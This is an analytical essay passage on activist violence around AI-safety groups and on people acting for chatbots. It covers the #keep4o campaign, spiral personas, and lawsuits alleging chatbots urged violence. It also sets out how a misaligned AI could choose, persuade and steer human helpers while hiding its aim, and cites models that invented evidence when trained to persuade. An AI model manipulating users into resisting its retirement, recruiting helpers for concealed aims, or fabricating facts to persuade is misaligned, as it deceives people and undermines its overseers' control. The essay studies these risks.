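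Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been having a mental health crisis and had not wanted to harm anyone (Newsday, 2026). She told the court that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, according to Courthouse News. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defence later attributed his behaviour to acute psychosis. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which generally means treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyers were not pursuing it at that stage.

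If the prosecutors are right and the suspect in the OpenAI firebomb attack acted alone, he was a self-starting volunteer, but neither point is settled. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes police looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might have helped him. If the defence is right about the psychosis, instructions from a movement might not have made much difference to him.

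### What could PauseAI have done?

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. Some online commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said he had joined the group's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He had held no role, attended no events and joined no campaigns.

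Anyone could join PauseAI's server, but active volunteers had to meet further requirements. In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, said that the group vets its volunteers and keeps tight control of its message. She said the suspect had got no further than the public server. If so, vetting ensured that he received no training, contacts or encouragement from organisers. But it did not protect PauseAI's reputation, because a journalist could find his name on the server and most readers don't know the difference between a chat forum member and a campaigner.

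PauseAI argues that closing the server would be worse, because frightened people would then be alone, with nobody urging restraint or offering them a peaceful way to act. Valerie Sizemore, a leader of another group, Stop AI, similarly told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people something to do other than violence. Both groups have an obvious interest in believing this, and the accused man had spent two years on PauseAI's server. But one failure is a poor measure of whether open forums help, because nobody hears about any attacks they prevent.

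Moderators could also have done more than warn him. In December 2025 he posted, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." This sounds ominous after an attack, but beforehand it could have come from someone who wanted people to write to their representatives.

When dangerous members are rare, even good moderators will flag mostly harmless people. Suppose one member of a hypothetical 10,000-member forum is planning violence. Its moderators have a 90% chance of flagging that person and wrongly flag only 1% of the rest. They will flag about 100 harmless people, so any one flagged member has a less than 1% chance of being the dangerous one. A warning can therefore be a sensible response to an ambiguous message, since reporting every such message to the police would mostly produce reports about harmless people.

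Stop AI had a clearer exchange with him. It says he joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The rule kept him from discussing violence on the forum, but it may also have meant that nobody there heard what he was thinking afterwards. A moderator who gets a question like that could ask privately why the person wants to know, although a volunteer may not be trained for the conversation that follows.

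### Two expulsions

Stop AI exists partly because PauseAI enforced its rules. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, openly breaking the law without violence, but PauseAI requires its members to obey the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men founded Stop AI in 2024, and the group later blocked the entrances of AI companies' offices and chained their doors shut.

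A rule against breaking the law is easier to apply than a rule against violence. A volunteer usually knows whether blocking a door is illegal, but might argue about whether damaging it is violent. But PauseAI loses people who want to go further, and then has no say over what they do. In this respect, expulsion resembles bin Laden's refusal to admit al-Shabab to al-Qaeda.

Expelling activists may not protect the group's name for long. Goldman's article describes PauseAI and Stop AI as similarly named groups that both faced questions after the attack on Altman's home. Outsiders who confuse the two will hold PauseAI responsible for the activists it removed.

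Stop AI then had to expel one of its own founders, Kirchner. According to Morgan (2026), writing for UnHerd, the dispute began after the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, in autumn 2025. Hall wanted to talk less about human extinction because he thought frightened people shut down. Kirchner apparently saw this as a retreat from the group's message. That November, he walked out of a planning meeting, then came back and asked for access to the group's money. When he was refused, he allegedly hit Hall several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but the group expelled him.

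He then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026. A member of Stop AI called the police to warn that he might be a danger to people working at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Goldman reports that callers told police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", but Morgan reports that Stop AI's members said they knew of no specific threat. Neither describes him attacking anyone at an AI company.

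Warning the police probably did more to protect other people than any of the group's other safeguards, because it let a possible target prepare. The group could give that warning only because Kirchner was a member. His colleagues knew his name, had seen how distressed he was and could take a recent alleged assault into account. PauseAI's moderators, by contrast, had only 34 messages from a stranger to judge by.

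A group has to expel someone it believes has assaulted its leader, but expulsion also cuts him off from people who might notice that he is getting worse. Kirchner's friends said he had been under great strain and was consumed by the thought that AI might hurt his sister. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, publicly asked people to find Kirchner and to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. Members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that began in Britain, have since been mentoring Stop AI, whose organisers have worked on building a stronger internal culture. Extinction Rebellion tries to create healthy relationships through mutual care, which it calls "regenerative culture".

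### Canning Town

Extinction Rebellion had trouble with volunteers even though they had not broken its rules. The movement let any group that accepted its principles, including nonviolence, act in its name. During the morning rush hour on 17 October 2019, one such group stopped an Underground train at Canning Town, in east London, by climbing onto the roof. Furious commuters dragged the protesters down, and film of the struggle spread quickly.

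Most members had opposed the plan beforehand. Many objected that it made no sense for a climate movement to stop electric public transport or antagonize people on their way to work. But the movement had no procedure for a majority to forbid an action, so the most optimistic group could decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The protesters may have fully shared the movement's aims and only misjudged how commuters would react.

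A nonviolence pledge can't prevent this kind of agency loss, because the protesters kept the pledge. Extinction Rebellion also found it hard to disown them. It could say that most members disagreed with the protest, but under its own rules the protest was still an Extinction Rebellion action. PauseAI, by contrast, could truthfully say that the man accused of attacking Altman's home had never taken part in one of its campaigns.

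The organisers said afterwards that they would look for ways to bring people together. In January 2023 the British movement went much further and announced that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic. This came more than three years and a pandemic after Canning Town, so that incident was at most one reason among several. The decision shows that a decentralised movement can change course, but the change took a long time, and people who preferred disruption could continue under other names.

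Movements that want to keep local groups independent could require approval only for actions that affect large numbers of bystanders. They would lose some speed and secrecy. Groups that disagreed could still go ahead, but the movement could then say they had broken a rule.

### Did the movement's rhetoric contribute?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both AI groups, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised when someone who constantly hears that human extinction is imminent turns to extreme action. She thought this could radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody told them to be violent. She accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom". Altman wrote after the attack that fear about AI was justified, but asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

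PauseAI replied that critics were using one man's actions to discredit peaceful advocacy. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating people who want to destroy technology by force with people who want to regulate or pause it. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns could cause resentment. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports another view, that the industry can make people desperate by describing AI as inevitable and disruptive.

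Weiss-Blatt's argument is hard to test with one case, especially one in which the defence says the accused was psychotic. The fear is also hard to attribute to any one group. Morgan notes that in 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies themselves compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Someone frightened by that idea in 2026 could have picked it up from OpenAI, a newspaper or a protest group.

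But her argument doesn't require anybody to incite violence, and Shapiro's distinction between underlying and induced preferences helps explain why it is plausible. A campaigner and a volunteer may both want to prevent extinction and both think it is close. The campaigner believes that a treaty is achievable and that violence would wreck the chances of getting one. The volunteer has heard about the danger many times but much less often about the treaty and how violence would harm its chances, and may conclude that nothing peaceful will work in time. Banning violence doesn't explain to such a person why the group thinks it would fail.

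Groups can therefore reduce this risk without hiding what they believe about AI, by giving the case for peaceful methods as much attention as the case for alarm. Some Stop AI members came to a similar view. Wynd Kaufmyn, a Stop AI organiser, told Morgan that the group wanted to be honest about the stakes without making the message "all doom". The group began to talk more about surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons. It is unknown whether this lowers the chance of violence, and people can become angry about job losses too.

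### The argument over harder tactics

The movement had argued about civil disobedience almost from the beginning. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, written soon after a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development, warned that petitions might not be enough. It suggested that campaigners consider direct action if the threat began to look more likely, but said they couldn't simply copy the climate movement.

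By November 2025 the dispute was also about how large the movement should be. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* argued that broadening its appeal would inevitably mean losing control over what individuals did for the cause. The researcher Anton Leicht, a sceptic, thought a popular campaign would risk linking reasonable organisations to protesters whom the public saw as cranks. PauseAI US wanted a broad movement anyway and welcomed anyone who agreed with its proposed solutions, whatever their reasons for worrying about AI.

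On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated at its San Francisco headquarters. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police arrested at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. The article correctly calls him Stop AI's co-founder, but Stop AI had stated in April that it removed him in 2025, and Morgan had reported that he left that August after internal disputes. Removing a founder evidently doesn't stop people from connecting him with the group, particularly when its members are protesting outside the same building.

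Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same headquarters. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists his demands: that Anthropic stop working on AI that improves itself, stop training and developing AI altogether, and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. He was still fasting on 2 December.

Hunger strikes fall outside most of the safeguards. They are legal and nonviolent and risk only the striker's health, so neither PauseAI's rule against lawbreaking nor Stop AI's commitment to nonviolence would forbid one. They can also spread without an organiser. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days in September 2025, and within days a filmmaker, Michaël Trazzi, followed his example outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. A cautious group can lose volunteers to harder tactics without expelling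 anyone. Trazzi told Transformer that a PauseAI protest he went to had frustrated him because it was so small and short, and that he wanted a tactic people couldn't overlook as easily.

Supporters of the cause disagreed about whether the fasts were worthwhile. One person who responded to *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the 2025 strike, said that a hunger strike can either win public attention or force somebody to give in. They thought this one could not force anyone to give in and was highly unlikely to win attention, because it would mostly reach people who already agreed. They were half right, because according to Morgan, neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded, but the strikes did get coverage in Business Insider, The Verge and elsewhere.

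*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgently AI safety advocates warn of the danger and how open they are to drastic measures. Critics could call this insincere, but one would also expect it if most people who fear extinction still think drastic measures would backfire or be wrong. The gap puts pressure on the leaders of cautious groups, because each time they repeat that time is short, their most impatient supporters have more reason to ask why they aren't doing more.

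### What is a disavowal worth?

When a protest group condemns an attack, outsiders can learn very little from the statement alone about whether the group was involved, because a guilty group would condemn it too. A rebel leader in peace talks has the same problem.

An invented example shows how little. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a group encouraged an attack, and then learns something about the group. If a guilty group would behave that way with probability g, and an innocent group with probability i, the observer should now put the chance of guilt at

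0.2g / (0.2g + 0.8i)

| What the observer learns (illustrative) | Guilty groups that would do it (g) | Innocent groups that would do it (i) | Chance of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group condemns the attack | 90% | 99% | 19% |
| The group says nothing | 10% | 1% | 71% |
| Before the attack, the group had expelled activists for breaking the law | 10% | 50% | 5% |

A group has to condemn the attack because staying silent would ruin its position, even though condemnation persuades few people and barely improves that position. Expelling its boldest members in advance, as in the last row, helps much more, because a group that wanted violence would rarely do so.

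PauseAI's most persuasive evidence is of this sort. Elmore had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter over a much milder form of lawbreaking, and lost two committed activists by doing so. The moderators also warned Moreno-Gama before the attack, when they had no headlines to worry about. His ban from the server is weaker evidence, because PauseAI imposed it only after the news broke, when any group would have done the same. A written rule against violence falls somewhere in between. Any group can easily publish one, so it becomes convincing only when the group has enforced it against somebody it would rather have kept.

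Cooperation with investigators is convincing because a guilty group has something to lose by it. PauseAI disclosed the embarrassing detail that a moderator had begun deleting the suspect's messages, as part of its normal procedure for banned users, and had stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Stop AI had even more to lose by calling the police about Kirchner, since the call drew national attention to the possibility that one of its own founders was dangerous. Precise claims also help, because anyone with access to the server's records can check whether there were 34 messages and a warning. Stop AI's account of its exchange with the suspect can be checked in the same way.

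Even a fully credible disavowal answers only the charge that the group wanted the attack. Weiss-Blatt instead thought that sincere, peaceful people were frightening others into violence, and a group can't refute that by pointing to the people it has expelled. Its record of expulsions might even lead it to think that it had already dealt with the problem.

A group's disavowal also has to convince the next volunteer, who may care less about whether the group is innocent than about whether it is secretly pleased. Rescue America's response to David Gunn's killing could have sounded like approval to a sympathiser. After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI wished him and his family safety, which a sympathiser could not take as approval. Stop AI's members had made their view clear several months before that attack. At a vigil in late 2025, after Kirchner's disappearance, they prayed for the people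 who work at AI companies and called their lives sacred. Nobody could dismiss this as damage control, and a volunteer who cared what the group thought would have known in advance that it would not approve of an attack.

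## What have people done on behalf of AI systems without being directed?

A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might need people to act for it. Nobody has documented a clear case of anyone doing this. But people have campaigned to save a chatbot, spread manifestos that chatbots wrote and, in a few cases, set out to commit violence after a chatbot allegedly encouraged them.

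Such behaviour has three possible explanations. The system may have had an aim and produced its text to get people to serve that aim. The cause may instead be unplanned drift, in which training and users' tastes favour chatbots that move people to act. Or it may be coincidence, and the person would have done much the same without the chatbot. To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know what the system said, whether it raised the idea before the user did, and whether the act could have helped the system.

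### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Within hours, people were posting petitions and testimonials on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This time protest didn't change the decision, and OpenAI retired the model on 13 February. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found that posting peaked around the retirement, above its level the previous August.

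Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. Many users also resented having no choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai thinks this resentment turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights, although her data show only that the two occurred together. The posts came from just 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief when they write for an audience.

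Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o to be restored or maintained. Only 3.5% called for long-term preservation or independent use, for example by publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Wu used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts and has so far checked only part of the results against a human's sorting.

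If GPT-4o had wanted to survive, publishing its weights would have helped it most, because OpenAI could not have withdrawn every copy. Few campaigners asked for this. Most wanted things that would help them as customers, as one would expect if the campaign was their own idea. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4o had no aim of surviving, since volunteers often make choices their leader would not have made.

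Neither study examined what GPT-4o had said to the campaigners. Some may have asked it for help with their posts, and it may have encouraged others, but the public posts can't show how often this happened or who suggested it.

Drift is enough to explain why some users protest a model's retirement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering, so the company already knew that the model could please people too much. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If a company trains a model to be pleasant to talk to, some users will be upset to lose it, and some of them will protest.

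People acting on behalf of a model could matter for safety even if no model plans it. According to Wu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff posted in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. If a company wanted to withdraw a model because it was unsafe, the users most attached to it would have the strongest reason to resist.

### The spiral personas

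Other people have gone further and posted on a chatbot's behalf. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes users who began doing this after they came to believe they had "awakened" a character, or persona, in a chatbot. Lopez calls these characters spiral personas because they wrote so often about spirals, which seemed to stand for AI unity and self-awareness.

Lopez searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. She didn't use AI systems to help, in case they sabotaged her work. She found almost no cases that fitted the pattern before January 2025, then a sudden increase around the start of April. Nearly all the cases seemed to begin with ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o.

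In a typical case, the user first posted a long statement by the character about its own consciousness. The user then posted less about their earlier interests, and the chatbot came to write most of the account's posts. Many users spread "seeds" (prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots) or "spores" (files that preserve one character so a user can recreate it elsewhere). Some campaigned for AI rights. Others published manifestos, often with the stated purpose of getting the characters' ideas into future models' training data.

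These acts could serve an aim that a chatbot character might have, because they produce more characters like it. Lopez took seriously the possibility that some of this was deliberate, but she thought the characters had most likely come by chance on a pattern that spreads, as parasites do in nature without intending to.

A made-up example shows how drift could look like a plan. Suppose chatbots produce 100,000 odd characters, and 1% of them happen to urge their users to post about them. If half of the urged users post, compared with 1% of everyone else, there will be 500 posters who were urged and 990 who were not. Someone searching Reddit would find that about a third of the characters posted there had asked for publicity, although only 1% of all the characters did. If the posts contain seeds, the characters that asked for publicity will also be overrepresented among the copies.

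Lopez couldn't correct for this because she could only find people who posted. She had few full transcripts, so she usually couldn't see who had first suggested a project. She also gives no count of cases. She based her list of likely risk factors, which includes heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, on her impressions of the accounts rather than a comparison with other users.

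### Who was leading whom?

In the longest reply to Lopez, a commenter called nostalgebraist complained that she had described the texts in detail but said little about what the users believed. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a conscious being in trouble has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, which the commenter called misguided altruism. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians think it is true.

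Lopez replied that she hadn't wanted to psychoanalyse strangers or expose them to hostility. She agreed that many acted from altruism or curiosity, but thought the chatbots had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance. Other commenters thought the chatbots had probably reinforced an existing feeling rather than created it.

Another commenter defended the comparison with infection, arguing that whether or not a chatbot is conscious, the claims that spread will be the ones that make people want to spread them. But as nostalgebraist replied, explaining why a claim makes people want to spread it still requires some account of the people who hear it.

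The seeds may also transmit very little. One reply compared them to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in a way they already could. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and got a similar character about half the time, which fits the idea that the model already had the potential to produce it. Others pointed out that language models had been writing about their own awareness for years, and that some of the imagery seemed to come from online horror fiction in their training data.

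The user's beliefs also seem to shape the character. Lopez found some characters that opposed the whole spiral ideology, and she thought they were simply mirroring their users. A human leader has to persuade followers to agree with him, while a chatbot can produce the same agreement by adopting the follower's views, so the follower ends up choosing what to do. This reduces preference divergence, but it wouldn't help a system with a definite aim of its own.

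The characters also had little success with anything difficult. Some wrote plans for replacing human civilisation, which Lopez found silly and unrealistic. In one exchange between two characters, written in a simple code, she found explicit commitments to nonviolence and preserving life. She noticed the phenomenon waning in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, though new cases continued to appear.

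### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle, armed, and said he wanted to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it responded with admiration.

Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced Chail at the Central Criminal Court in London on 5 October 2023, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *R -v- Chail* (2023). Chail received nine years, to begin in a high-security psychiatric hospital. According to DailyAI's *Jaswant Singh Chail is sentenced to nine years in prison*, psychiatrists thought he was psychotic when police arrested him, but the judge stressed that Chail had started planning long before his illness worsened.

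The messages are the best evidence in any of the violent cases, because prosecutors presented them in court. They show that the chatbot, Sarai, encouraged Chail, but he chose the target himself. He said he wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre by British-led troops at Amritsar. The Queen's death would not have helped Sarai, and a companion app that approves of almost everything its user says will sometimes approve of a plan to kill someone. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve, but it is hard to see an aim behind its replies.

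### Allegations against Gemini and ChatGPT

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father sued Google in March 2026, claiming that its chatbot Gemini was responsible. According to the complaint, which Wallman quotes in *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide*, Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was a conscious superintelligence, that they were in love, and that he had been chosen to "free" it from "digital captivity". The complaint also alleges that Gemini pushed him to stage a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport.

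O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, reports that the man had turned to Gemini for comfort during a divorce. According to a lawsuit, he went out armed, looking for a humanoid robot and a truck to intercept, but the truck never appeared.

Google disputes this account. A spokesperson told the Miami Herald that the exchanges were fantasy role-play. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, the company said that Gemini is designed not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, but that AI models are not perfect. The company also said that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The Wall Street Journal reviewed the transcripts and reported that Gemini reminded him several times that it was a language model playing a role, according to a copy of the report on the Minnesota House of Representatives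 website. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* says the case was at an early stage in April 2026 and Google had not yet filed an answer.

If the allegations are true, Gavalas acted under direction rather than as a self-starting volunteer, because Gemini gave him a place to go and a task to carry out. His is also the only one of these violent cases in which the alleged purpose was to help the chatbot.

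But the mission could not have freed Gemini. There was no truck to intercept, and an attack would have drawn attention to the conversations. The story resembles science fiction about a captive machine. A model continuing such a story could produce these instructions without wanting to be free, and they would be just as dangerous to someone who believed them.

It is still disputed whether Gavalas or Gemini introduced the captivity story. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports the family's claim that Gemini adopted a persona Gavalas had never requested. To Vima's *Gemini said they could only be together if he killed himself* reports that his father found chat logs that fill 2,000 printed pages, so a court may be able to settle the question.

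Another lawsuit concerns Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old from Connecticut whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her in 2025. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. O'Brien reports no claim that Soelberg acted for the chatbot's benefit, and her death served no aim that ChatGPT could plausibly have had. If the allegation is right, a system can influence who becomes a victim even when it gains nothing.

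### How many people might act for a chatbot?

Surveys suggest that many people have some kind of social relationship with AI. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium quality than as high or low.

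A Young Life survey in 11 countries found that more than a third of adolescents and young adults had an AI companion. Most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have significant social or emotional interactions with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). A third of that group, or about 9% of these adults overall, consider the AI a friend.

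Counting messages gives a much smaller figure. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. The figures are compatible, because if 27% of users each devoted 7% of their messages to such subjects, and everyone sent the same number of messages, the total would be about 1.9%.

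Having an AI companion also doesn't mean someone will act on its behalf. Lopez put ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million in 2025. Wu's 6,270 accounts would be about one for every 30,000 of them, even though posting on X takes little effort. The figure leaves out people who signed petitions or complained elsewhere, but it suggests that only a tiny share of users will act even when a model they like is about to disappear.

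If a tiny share of a huge audience volunteers, that can still be thousands of people, and they won't be typical users. Gallup found more loneliness among people who used AI as a friend, but couldn't tell which caused the other. Lopez was surprised to find that romantic or sexual role-play did not seem to predict who would become a publicist for a spiral persona. Companionship surveys may therefore be a poor guide to who would volunteer.

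### Aim, drift or coincidence?

Drift is the best explanation for #keep4o and probably for most of the spiral personas. Chail's choice of target looks like a coincidence, although the chatbot's encouragement may have made him more determined. The Gavalas lawsuit describes something closer to an aim, but its central claims are unproven. The alleged mission also makes more sense as fiction than as an escape plan.

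Better evidence would come from the conversations. Researchers could check whether a model brings up its own survival with users who have never mentioned it, and whether it does so more often near its retirement. They could also give it a false retirement date and see whether its requests change. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, similarly argues that the comparison with parasites should now produce predictions.

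Drift could also give a later system an aim to copy. Lopez warned that future models would learn from the #keep4o campaign that users can reverse a retirement. They will probably also learn from the same training data that the second campaign was larger and failed.

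## Would a misaligned AI be able to aim its volunteers?

Nobody has shown that a chatbot has ever recruited people for an aim of its own, so the best available evidence comes from the record of human leaders and from experiments on how people respond to AI.

A misaligned AI would have an advantage over bin Laden. He could write to a few commanders or address everybody at once, but he couldn't talk privately with each of his admirers. A popular chatbot talks privately with millions of people and answers their questions at any hour. This would strengthen all four of the shop owner's means of control, though by very different amounts.

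| Means of control | What an AI could do that a leader of strangers can't | What would still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Learn about people before asking them for anything | They keep their own aims |
| Informing | Explain, answer questions and correct mistakes in private | It can't explain an aim it is hiding |
| Watching | Ask each person what happened | It mostly knows what people choose to type |
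| Rewarding and punishing | Give or withhold approval and company | People can close the app |

### Choosing whom to ask

A leader who broadcasts can't see who is listening, and the boldest listeners may be the first to act. An AI could learn about each person in conversation before asking them to do anything. William Seymour, a cybersecurity lecturer at King's College London, says that chatbots are still new enough for people to overlook a possible ulterior motive, and that users share far more than their awareness of the risks would justify. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. People revealed more about themselves over that time, and the increase was faster when the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

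So far, knowing about people has added little to a chatbot's power to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person increased its persuasive effect by less than half a percentage point on average. In the relationship study, people were at first less willing to take advice from a personalised chatbot than from an ordinary one. The chatbots with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so the instruction to personalise may itself have put people off. Willingness then rose in every group, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than tailoring.

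An AI could also use what it knew to decide whom to approach, and this might help it much more. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, but changed behaviour mainly among people who already did. An AI recruiting helpers would therefore do best to look for people who nearly agreed with it. The experiment assigned people to chatbots at random, so its results can't show how well an AI would choose whom to approach.

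An AI that chose its helpers well would still have a problem that most human leaders don't have. Bin Laden's admirers knew roughly what he wanted, but an AI that hid its aim would have to recruit people for some other cause, and they would then serve that cause. Suppose a system wanted to stay in use and recruited people who believed that AI systems deserve moral consideration. They would be useful as long as they thought shutting it down would wrong it. If they came to believe that it suffered while running, the same conviction would lead them to demand that the company switch it off. The system could not correct them without revealing its real aim.

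### Can it tell them what it wants?

Published rules are hard to follow partly because readers can't ask anyone to explain them. A chatbot can answer questions, and conversation also persuades better than a written message. In the 2025 experiments, talking to a model, for nine minutes on average, shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved people's average agreement with a political statement by about 12 points on a 100-point scale.

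AI can now persuade people in text conversations better than skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Practising against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results. They matched the AI only when the experimenters made it write short messages at human speed, which suggests that its advantage came from how much information it could supply.

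In Shapiro's model, followers discount what a leader tells them because they know he wants something slightly different. People who don't suspect an AI of having its own aim have no reason to discount its advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), tested how quickly people learn to discount an AI's advice. Participants discussed a series of reasoning puzzles with an AI that was consistently right, consistently wrong or right half the time. Their trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, slightly more often than the one that was always right.

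An AI could therefore mislead its helpers for some time if they couldn't check what it told them. But people who act in the world usually see some of the results, whereas participants in an experiment can't easily look up the answer to a puzzle.

Persuading people and informing them accurately can also conflict. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials and rewarded them for changing a juror's mind. When the juror was hard to convince, the models invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six afterwards. They also became worse at recognising their own inventions. The juror was another AI model, so people might react differently, but Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar conflict with human participants in 2025. In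 the conditions they estimated to be the most persuasive, about 30% of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Invented facts can affect how well an AI aims its volunteers, because volunteers plan with the facts they have. The Earth Liberation Front's arsonists in Seattle were committed, but they didn't know where the engineered trees were. An AI that won people over with invented facts might get more of them to act but also make them more likely to do the wrong thing. Wei and colleagues also found that guidance on honest tactics, honest examples and penalties for misconduct reduced the problem, so training for persuasion doesn't have to produce this much invention.

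### From an opinion to a chosen act

A leader with a specific goal needs a particular person to do a particular thing at a particular time. Most research on AI persuasion measures only opinions, but several recent studies measured what people did.

In the petition experiments, 14,779 British adults could sign with their real names and email addresses right after a conversation. The researchers who tested the debaters also compared how well AI and professional fundraisers persuaded people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most about a personal problem and the rest about hobbies, then asked two to three weeks later whether they had followed its advice. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a chatbot to randomly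 chosen patients before their appointments at a Chinese hospital, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits.

| Action | What difference the AI made |
|---|---|
| Signing a real petition | People were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 in the other |
| Giving to charity | People gave an extra 21 pence of each £1, against an extra 7 pence after talking to a fundraiser |
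| Following personal advice | 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% of those who talked about hobbies |
| Medical treatment | Prescriptions fell by 4.6 percentage points and tests rose by 2.7, although only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it |

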